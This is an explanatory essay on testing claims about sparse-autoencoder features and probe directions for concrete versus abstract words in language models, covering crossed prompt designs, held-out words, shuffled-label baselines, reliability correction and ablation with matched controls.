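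Other work makes it plausible that a model has several mechanisms for one task. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared examples with instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city" on about 50 tasks. They selected the 20 most effective heads for each kind of prompt. Most of the heads differed between the two sets, but the overlap was larger than the fewer than one head expected by chance, with seven shared in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B.

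Adding both the function vectors from examples and those from instructions usually worked better than adding either alone. This could mean that they carry different information, but in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well. Davidson and colleagues also point out that their method may have missed a common representation.

### From relations to word categories

Applying these results to word categories requires an inference. A vector for "apple → fruit" represents the task of naming a category, not membership of the category "fruit", so the same vector should serve for "hammer → tool". Opiełka and colleagues also read their vectors at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, rather than at the word being categorised.

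Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, studied something closer to a word category. They gave Llama-70B a list and asked it to find, for example, the fruit. An attention head compares a query vector q at the current token with a key vector kᵢ at each earlier token. The larger the score q · kᵢ, the more attention token i receives. The query acts much like the weights of a probe, except that the model itself uses the score.

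Sen Sharma and colleagues took the queries of certain attention heads from a prompt that asked for a fruit and patched them into a prompt that asked for a vehicle in a different list. In tests of this kind, the model switched to the item that matched the patched queries 86% of the time. Patching the same heads also worked for people's professions (84%), less well for nationalities (50%), and hardly at all for rhymes (4%), which depend on sound rather than meaning.

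The queries also worked well when the list had a different layout or was in another language, so the keys of the fruit words must still match the old query. This is evidence for a shared direction that the model uses to choose its answer, as the category-level view predicts. But the evidence concerns narrow categories such as fruit and vehicles, and may not extend to all concrete words.

The queries transferred poorly when the question came before the list. The model could then check each item while reading it and store the result at that item, so it had less need for a query at the end. The contextual view is therefore right about this change of format, because the model relied on a different mechanism even though the words and the question were the same.

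### Features that track a number without controlling behaviour

An SAE feature can also track a property without controlling the model's behaviour. In a 2026 forum experiment, an experimenter fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B to adopt a personality from numbers in the prompt, such as 0.94 for neuroticism. Some SAE features had correlations of around 0.9 with the number, but steering them had little or no reliable effect on the model's personality.

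The experimenter then built a direction from the difference between prompts with high and low neuroticism. Adding this direction changed the personality of the model's responses. The experimenter also ranked the features in the dictionary by their alignment with the direction. The features that tracked the number had a median rank of 7,695, and none were in the top 32. The features that distinguished anxious from calm text had a median rank of 70, and 11 were in the top 32.

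The full direction changed measured neuroticism by 1.27 per unit of steering. A version rebuilt from its eight largest SAE components changed it by 0.88, and versions with 32 and 128 components changed it by 2.08 and 1.09. A direction for a whole trait can therefore work through a fairly small set of features, even if the most obvious candidates are not among them.

Two details weaken the comparison. The experimenter found both the direction and the trait features by contrasting high- and low-trait prompts, which makes some overlap likely. In a test with 90 responses, the number in the prompt also had almost no correlation with the neuroticism the model expressed (−0.015), so features that detect the number were unlikely to control behaviour. The split was also not universal, since 13 of the features that detected harmful requests were among the 32 most aligned with the steering direction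 for refusing them.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a more general reason why a feature's activity does not reveal its effect. Suppose activations have two coordinates, but the second is zero in every natural prompt. The output could be F = x or G = x + 5y, and no set of natural prompts would distinguish them. Steering along y would change nothing under F and a lot under G. To predict the effect, a researcher needs the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in each coordinate:

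effect ≈ Δ · ∇F,

where Δ is the change to the activation.

Guo and colleagues give an example with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that an activity-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the feature in 23rd place changed the activations only a quarter as much, but raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after their main analysis, but the overall results agree with it. When an ablation had any effect, gradients correctly predicted its direction in 91–97% of cases, and a linear probe did so in 17–35%. A feature that is active on every concrete word could therefore have no effect on the output, or an effect opposite to what its label suggests.

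### Why ablating one feature may show nothing

Removing a feature for a category may not change a model's output, even when the model relies on that category, because other features can carry the same information. Suppose a model treats a word as concrete if the evidence for concreteness exceeds 2, and two features each contribute 3. Removing either feature leaves 3, so the decision stays the same, but removing both changes it. A researcher who ablated the features one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

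*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar pattern in an image classifier. Suppressing any one of eight selected features never changed the predicted class, and the paper concludes that the evidence is spread over several features. Removing a group of features can have a much larger effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), ablating nine features together reduced a language model's accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating random sets of similarly active features left accuracy at 93.6% on average. With another sparse autoencoder and task, though, ablating the selected features lowered accuracy by only 4.3 percentage points.

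Later parts of the model can also compensate for a missing component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another made up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation after ablating single heads, but described it as imperfect and noisy. Partly for this reason, patching one head was often too weak to affect the answer, so Sen Sharma and colleagues had to patch a group of heads at once.

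Compensation need not mean that the model detects damage and responds to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some components oppose a signal all the time, so that removing the signal also removes the opposition. They studied how four models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the difference between the two verdicts. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons and measured the contribution E of components further on:

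E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it has the value for the opposite verdict. The constant "own" is the part of the component's contribution that does not depend on the signal, and γ is the component's response to the signal. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. Suppose the main neuron contributes 4 to the right answer, a counterweight has own = 0 and γ = −2, and everything else contributes 3. The total is 4 − 2 + 3 = 5. Without the neuron's signal, the counterweight contributes 0 and the total is 3, so the ablation lowers the score by only 2, although the neuron's direct contribution was 4.

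Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 followed this rule reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues had selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. They also mainly tested one task, and the straight line holds only for λ between −1 and 1. Still, the line predicted results at intermediate values of λ that they had not used to fit it. This is evidence for steady opposition rather than a backup that suddenly switches on.

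Their analysis also shows that setting a neuron to zero does not necessarily remove its information. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. Its neutral value is 2, and zero is even lower than the value for "false", so setting the neuron to zero pushes the model towards "false" even when the statement is true. SAE features are less prone to this problem because they are already zero on most inputs.

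Most of the work on compensation concerns heads, layers and neurons, so the size of the effect for SAE features is less certain. Even so, if ablating one of the features that CharlesL found for concrete words in Gemma 3 270M left the output unchanged, the model could still be relying on concreteness through the others.

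## How to test a claim about an individual feature

Neuronpedia lists a feature in Gemma 3 12B with the machine-written label "abstract thematic nouns that name concepts, states, or events". A label like this is a hypothesis. To test a similar claim, such as "feature X detects concrete words", a researcher should present the same words in several formats and score the feature on words that weren't used to choose it. The researcher should also test a category direction on the same data, because it may detect concrete words even if the feature does not. Most of these tests take little compute. Showing that the model uses the feature also requires ablation.

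The researcher should decide in advance what counts as success, such as precision and recall of at least 80% in every format. Marques and colleagues recommend fixing the categories before extracting any activations, since a researcher who has seen the results can pick the definition that gives the cleanest separation. A cutoff on human concreteness ratings would work as a definition. The abstract list should include words with no political or social content, such as "symmetry".

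### Crossing words with formats

In a crossed design, every word appears in every format. For example, 100 concrete and 100 abstract words in six formats make 1,200 prompts. Half the prompts in each format contain a concrete word, so the format gives no information about the category.

Later analysis can't make up for a design that isn't crossed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) checks whether probes rely on an activation's position in a chain of reasoning by shuffling the labels within each position. A researcher could also shuffle labels within each prompt template. But in the first experiment on Gemma 3 270M, each category had its own template, so all the labels within a template were the same and shuffling would have changed nothing.

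Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, used a crossed design to study directions meant to show whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, put identical tasks into all of them, and computed a difference of means for each of the 36 pairs. Directions from different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when the pair of framings stayed the same, but the similarity fell to 0.37 when the pair changed. Adding more tasks would not have revealed this dependence on the framings, because each direction was already precise.

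In a study of concreteness, the words define the contrast, whereas the framings define it in Noël's experiment. Because the format only surrounds the words, changing it may matter less than changing the framing did. But the choice of words could matter a great deal, so the researcher needs many words as well as several formats.

The formats should differ in the text before the word. Gemma 3 processes text from left to right, so the activation at "limestone" is the same in "The word limestone" and "The word limestone is". A researcher who reads activations at the target word would count one format twice. Hu and colleagues' templates end with the word and a full stop, so all the wording that varies comes before the word. It also helps to begin every format with some other word, because many tokenizers use one token for a word at the start of a text and another for the same word after a space.

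When a word has several tokens, Hu and colleagues average their activations. Reading the last token is also reasonable, as long as the rule is the same in every format. Marques and colleagues find a word's tokens from its character position in the original text, because searching for matching token strings is unreliable.

### Matching the two lists

The concrete and abstract lists should have similar distributions of frequency, length, token count and spelling. Spelling is the hardest to match in English because many abstract nouns end in "-ity", "-ness" or "-tion". Researchers can add concrete words with these endings, such as "station", and abstract words without them, such as "luck". Researchers can match other properties closely. In Hu and colleagues' balanced list, for example, the correlation between concreteness and the number of close neighbours in meaning was only −0.018.

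To check that the concrete and abstract words are matched, the researcher can train a classifier on only their frequency, length, token count and letters. If the classifier can tell new concrete words from new abstract ones, a feature unrelated to concreteness could too. Noël ran a similar check on the 400 prompts that earlier studies used to score directions for evaluation awareness. A classifier that used only word counts reached an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of a category scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high score on those prompts is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents evaluation.

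### Holding out words, topics and formats

The researcher uses half the words to choose the feature and train the probes, then tests both the feature and the probes on the other half. Some formats should also appear only in the test. The test words still need to be new when the format is new, because a probe that has memorized "limestone" as concrete can give the right answer in any format where it can identify the word.

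*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses control tasks, which give each word a random label, to measure how much probes can memorize. On parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% accurate on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer did about as well on the real labels (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random ones, so it could have achieved most of its part-of-speech accuracy by memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer.

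They also point out that a probe can predict the random labels no better than chance for words absent from training. A control task is therefore most useful when the same words appear in training and testing. If all the test words are new, memorizing words can't raise the probe's accuracy.

Holding out whole topics is a stricter test than holding out individual words. If both halves of the concrete list contain minerals, a feature for minerals will seem to generalize to new words. The researcher could choose the feature using words for minerals, tools and animals, then test it on words for furniture and clothing. A feature for food or minerals would fail this test, but a feature for concreteness should pass.

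### Baselines

Shuffled labels show what score to expect by chance. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "concrete" and "abstract" among the test words, scores the feature again, and repeats this many times. Hu and colleagues use the standard formula for such a test,

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Each shuffle must give a word the same label in every format, because six prompts containing "limestone" are not six independent pieces of evidence.

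If the researcher uses the test words to pick the best of several features or layers, the researcher must do the same in each shuffled run. For example, the published scores for evaluation awareness used the best layer for each model. When Noël randomized the labels that give the direction its meaning, the resulting directions still reached 70–116% of the published scores.

An overlap score between two categories needs a baseline that the Gemma 3 270M study lacks, which is the overlap between two halves of one category. Suppose 25 concrete words and 25 abstract words activate sets of features with a Jaccard similarity of 0.15. If two groups of 25 concrete words have a similarity of 0.45, the category makes a large difference. If they have a similarity of 0.17, almost all of the difference between the concrete and abstract sets comes from using different words.

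Another baseline is an SAE trained on an untrained language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations. Another language model wrote labels for samples of 100 features and used the labels to predict where the features were active. In many settings, these predictions were about as accurate for random models as for trained ones. Accuracy fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a token received a new random vector. A consistent vector for each token is therefore enough to produce features with convincing labels.

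Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in the trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. A random model could therefore have a feature for "limestone", but that feature would miss other concrete words. Testing a feature on new words provides much of the same check as the random-model baseline and doesn't require training another SAE.

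One of Heap and colleagues' variants keeps the trained token vectors and randomizes everything else. This variant would be especially informative for Gemma 3 270M because token vectors make up most of its parameters. If the best feature in that variant detected new concrete words as well as feature X does, the vectors alone could explain X's performance.

A researcher can also restrict the SAE instead of the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts fixed at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 on a test of how well individual features identify concepts, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. Good scores on such tests therefore don't show that the SAE has found the model's own directions.

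One version of the random baseline is only partly random, because each direction can move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point falls to 0.8. A direction that moves this far can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a concreteness direction at right angles to its starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Completely fixed directions are therefore a cleaner baseline.

### Testing the feature and the direction together

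The researcher next tests feature X and the category direction on the same new words. Suppose there are 50 concrete and 50 abstract test words in three formats, and that feature X gives these invented results:

| Format | Concrete words active | Abstract words active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The word …" | 42 | 5 | 89% | 84% |
| "Please describe …" | 40 | 5 | 89% | 80% |
| "They argued about …" | 12 | 3 | 80% | 24% |

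Feature X passes the 80% mark in two formats but misses most concrete words in the third. An interpretability score might not have shown this failure. Tian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between features' interpretability scores and how reliably the features responded to new texts resembling their examples.

The researcher also trains a probe on each format and tests it on every format, always with new words. The results form a transfer table, shown here with invented AUROC values:

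| Trained on | Tested on "The word …" | Tested on "Please describe …" | Tested on "They argued about …" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The word …" | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| "Please describe …" | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| "They argued about …" | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| The other two formats | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Here feature X fails in "They argued about …", but the model still separates the categories in that format, and a direction learned from the other formats works there too. Off-diagonal values near 0.5 would mean that each probe works only in its own format, and values near 0 would mean that the direction had reversed.

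AUROC is better than accuracy here because a format can shift every word's score. Suppose concrete words score 1 and abstract words −1 in one format, but 5 and 3 in another. A probe with its cutoff at zero would classify every word in the second format as concrete and be right half the time. Concrete words in that format would still all score higher than abstract ones, so the AUROC would be 1.

The last row of the table is also a stricter test than training a probe on all three formats at once. Suppose concrete and abstract words differ along (1, 0, 0, 0) in the first format, (0, 1, 0, 0) in the second and (0, 0, 1, 0) in the third. The direction (1, 1, 1, 0) separates them in all three, so it counts as a shared direction for those formats. But if the words differ along (0, 0, 0, 1) in a fourth format, that direction will fail there, and the failure can be found only by testing on a format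 left out of training.

The researcher should also compute the difference of means in each format and compare these directions by cosine similarity. A low value doesn't rule out transfer. With a similarity of 0.37, a direction from one format still captures 37% of the distance between the category averages in another. That may be enough to separate the categories if words in the same category have similar scores along the direction. The cosine measures only how much the direction changes, so the researcher still needs the transfer table to see whether the change affects classification.

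### Correcting for noise

A low correlation or cosine can come from noisy measurements as well as from a real change between formats. The usual correction is

corrected r = observed r / √(R₁R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. A measurement's reliability is the correlation one would expect between two independent repetitions of it.

The Gemma 3 270M study found a correlation of 0.211 between features' biases on bare words and their biases in full prompts, but it did not measure the reliability of either. Corrected for unreliable measurement, the correlation would be 0.42 if both reliabilities were 0.5, and 0.84 if both were 0.25. The observed correlation could therefore mean that most features change their bias with the format or that most keep it.

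Each feature's measured bias is noisy as evidence about concrete and abstract words in general, because another 20 words would have given a somewhat different bias. If the claim were only about the 20 words in the study, the bias could be treated as noise-free, since the model gives the same activations each time it reads a prompt. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) treats a vision model's output on a fixed set of images as noise-free for the same reason.

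To estimate reliability, the researcher splits each category's words in half, computes every feature's bias in each half, and correlates the two sets of biases. Shorter lists are noisier, so this correlation, c, underestimates the reliability of the full list. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2c/(1 + c), corrects for this. For example, a correlation of 0.33 between halves implies a reliability of about 0.50 for the full list.

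*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses this method to study how irrelevant context changes language models' answers. The effects on individual questions were fairly reliable within each model, with an average correlation between halves of 0.73 on one benchmark. But they were almost uncorrelated between models, so noise alone could not explain the lack of agreement.

The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* explains that related errors can raise a correlation as well as lower it. This is a problem here because the same words appear in both formats, so even a feature that responds only to "blood" raises the correlation. The true correlation could therefore be lower than the measured 0.211.

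The crossed design solves this problem by correlating the biases from one half of the words in the first format with those from the other half in the second format. Suppose this correlation is 0.20, and the correlation between halves is 0.40 within each format. The corrected value is then 0.20 / √(0.40 × 0.40) = 0.50. Every correlation uses half the words, so the Spearman–Brown formula is unnecessary. The same method works for the cosine similarity between category directions.

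Corrected values can be very uncertain. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to an impossible 1.72. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* derives a standard error,

SE² = s² / (R₁R₂) + [r² / (4R₁R₂)] · (s₁²/R₁² + s₂²/R₂²),

where r is the observed correlation and s, s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of r, R₁ and R₂. If all three standard errors are 0.05, the 95% interval for the corrected 0.42 runs from about 0.22 to 0.62. For the corrected 0.84, it runs from 0.38 to 1.30, which is too wide to settle much. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) uses a simple rule for a similar problem. If the reliability of an effect between halves is below 0.3, the paper calls the effect unresolvable and does not treat a low correlation as evidence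 that there is no relationship. The remedy is to use more words.

### Other seeds and dictionary sizes

The researcher should then look for feature X in SAEs trained with other seeds and dictionary sizes, matching features by both encoder and decoder. The matching feature should have similar precision and recall on the test words. In a larger dictionary, narrower features may have absorbed some of X's words, so the researcher should record which features are active on the words that X's counterpart misses. If a few features cover those words, the claim may still hold for the group of features but not for X alone.

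If X doesn't reappear, the language model may still have such a feature. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three SAE designs, including the learned-threshold type used in the Gemma 3 270M study, recovered only 7–9% of the directions. A fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations.

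This test was probably harder for SAEs than a real model would be. It had about one active feature for every 5 dimensions, whereas the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B had one for every 7 to 29. The SAEs in the test also mainly recovered the most common directions, and a general feature for concrete words should be common.

### Ablation with matched controls

To test whether the model uses the feature, the researcher needs an output that should depend on concreteness. One option is to ask the model whether a person can touch the thing a word names, and measure the log odds of "yes" against "no". The gap is the average for concrete words minus the average for abstract words. The model has to answer accurately before any ablation, and a model as small as Gemma 3 270M may not. The researcher then needs an easier question or a larger model.

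To ablate the category direction w, scaled to length 1, the researcher uses

h′ = h − (w · h − m)w,

where m is the average of w · h over both categories in that format. Every word then has the same score along w. As with neurons, setting the score to zero instead could push all the words towards one category. The direction should come from other words and formats, so that the test shows whether the model uses the same direction in a new format.

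Each ablation needs its own controls. For feature X, these are random features that are active on about as many of the test words as X, with similar strength. Gerasimov and colleagues matched groups of features by total activity, but for a single feature, matching each control individually is better.

Projecting out a random direction is too weak a control for the category direction. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction usually accounts for very little of an activation, so removing it changes almost nothing. A better control is to add a random vector with the same length as the change that ablating w makes to the same activation.

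In a held-out format, the results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Intervention | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| Ablate feature X | 3.7 |
| Ablate one matched random feature | 3.5 to 4.0 |
| Ablate the category direction | 1.5 |
| Add a matched random vector | 3.6 to 4.1 |

The ranges cover 95% of the random controls. Ablating X has no more effect than ablating a random feature, so there is no evidence that the model relies on X in particular. Ablating the category direction removes most of the gap, far more than a random change of the same size, so the model's answer depends on that direction.

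Other features may supply the same information as X, so the researcher should also ablate all the features that favour concrete words at once and compare the effect with that of ablating equally large groups of matched features. The ablation should also cover the tokens after the word, because earlier layers may already have copied information about the word to them.

### Are probes too permissive?

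One objection to the transfer table is that a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of 100 words perfectly, even a random one, because each activation in Gemma 3 270M has 640 numbers. Accuracy on the training words therefore doesn't show that the model represents the distinction, but a probe trained on random labels will do no better than chance on new words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for being unlike the real task. In a control task, "love" would always be a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's label. The difference is smaller for concreteness, which depends mainly on the word, but the criticism is another reason to rely on new words. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the activations,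 instead of comparing accuracies. This measure reflects both the probe's final accuracy and how difficult the property is to extract.

Even on new words, a probe can rely on a property that accompanies concreteness throughout the test list, and matching can rule out only the properties that the researcher thought of. Using a difference of means doesn't avoid the problem, since Noël's directions with randomized labels involved no trained probe and still scored well. A probe may also find a direction that the model never uses, and only the ablation can check for this.

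### The cost and the smallest adequate version

Testing every word in every format takes little computation, because the prompts are only a few words long. Noël ran the main experiments on ten models, with all 36 pairs of framings, in about six hours on one consumer graphics card. Training SAEs takes far more computation, since Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a data-centre processor for each one. A researcher can avoid most of that work by using published SAEs, such as those in Gemma Scope 2.

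The number of formats needed is harder to determine. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably by evaluation awareness would take about nine framings, assuming the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. That number doesn't carry over directly to testing one feature in one model. A clear failure in one fair format is enough to reject the claim that feature X works in all formats, but the feature could succeed in four formats and still fail in a fifth.

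A reasonable minimum is 60 concrete and 60 abstract words, each in four formats, for a total of 480 prompts. The researcher uses half the words to choose the feature and train the probes, leaving out each format in turn, and keeps the other half for testing. With 30 concrete test words, a recall of 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073). That is precise enough to distinguish 80% recall from 50%, but not from 70%.

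The minimum also includes 200 shuffles of the labels, the transfer table, and two more SAEs, one with a different seed and one with a different size. SAEs trained on random models aren't needed, because testing on new words already reveals features that respond to only one word. Ablation is also optional if the researcher doesn't claim that the model uses the feature.

The table below gives the claim that each pattern of results would support. All the scores are for new words.

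| Pattern of results | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Feature X or the probe scores no higher than with shuffled labels | None |
| Probes beat shuffled labels within each format but score about 0.5 in the others | Separation |
| A probe trained on some formats works in those left out, but feature X misses many concrete words in at least one | Shared direction |
| A small group of features covers the category in every format and returns with other seeds and sizes, but no single feature does | Shared features, without a single detector |
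| Feature X has high precision and recall in every format, including those left out, and returns with other seeds and sizes | Shared features, with X as a detector of concrete words |
| Ablating the direction reduces the gap more than matched random vectors do, but ablating X does no more than matched features | Use of the direction, with no evidence that the model relies on X in particular |
| Ablating X reduces the gap more than matched features do, including in formats left out | Use of feature X |
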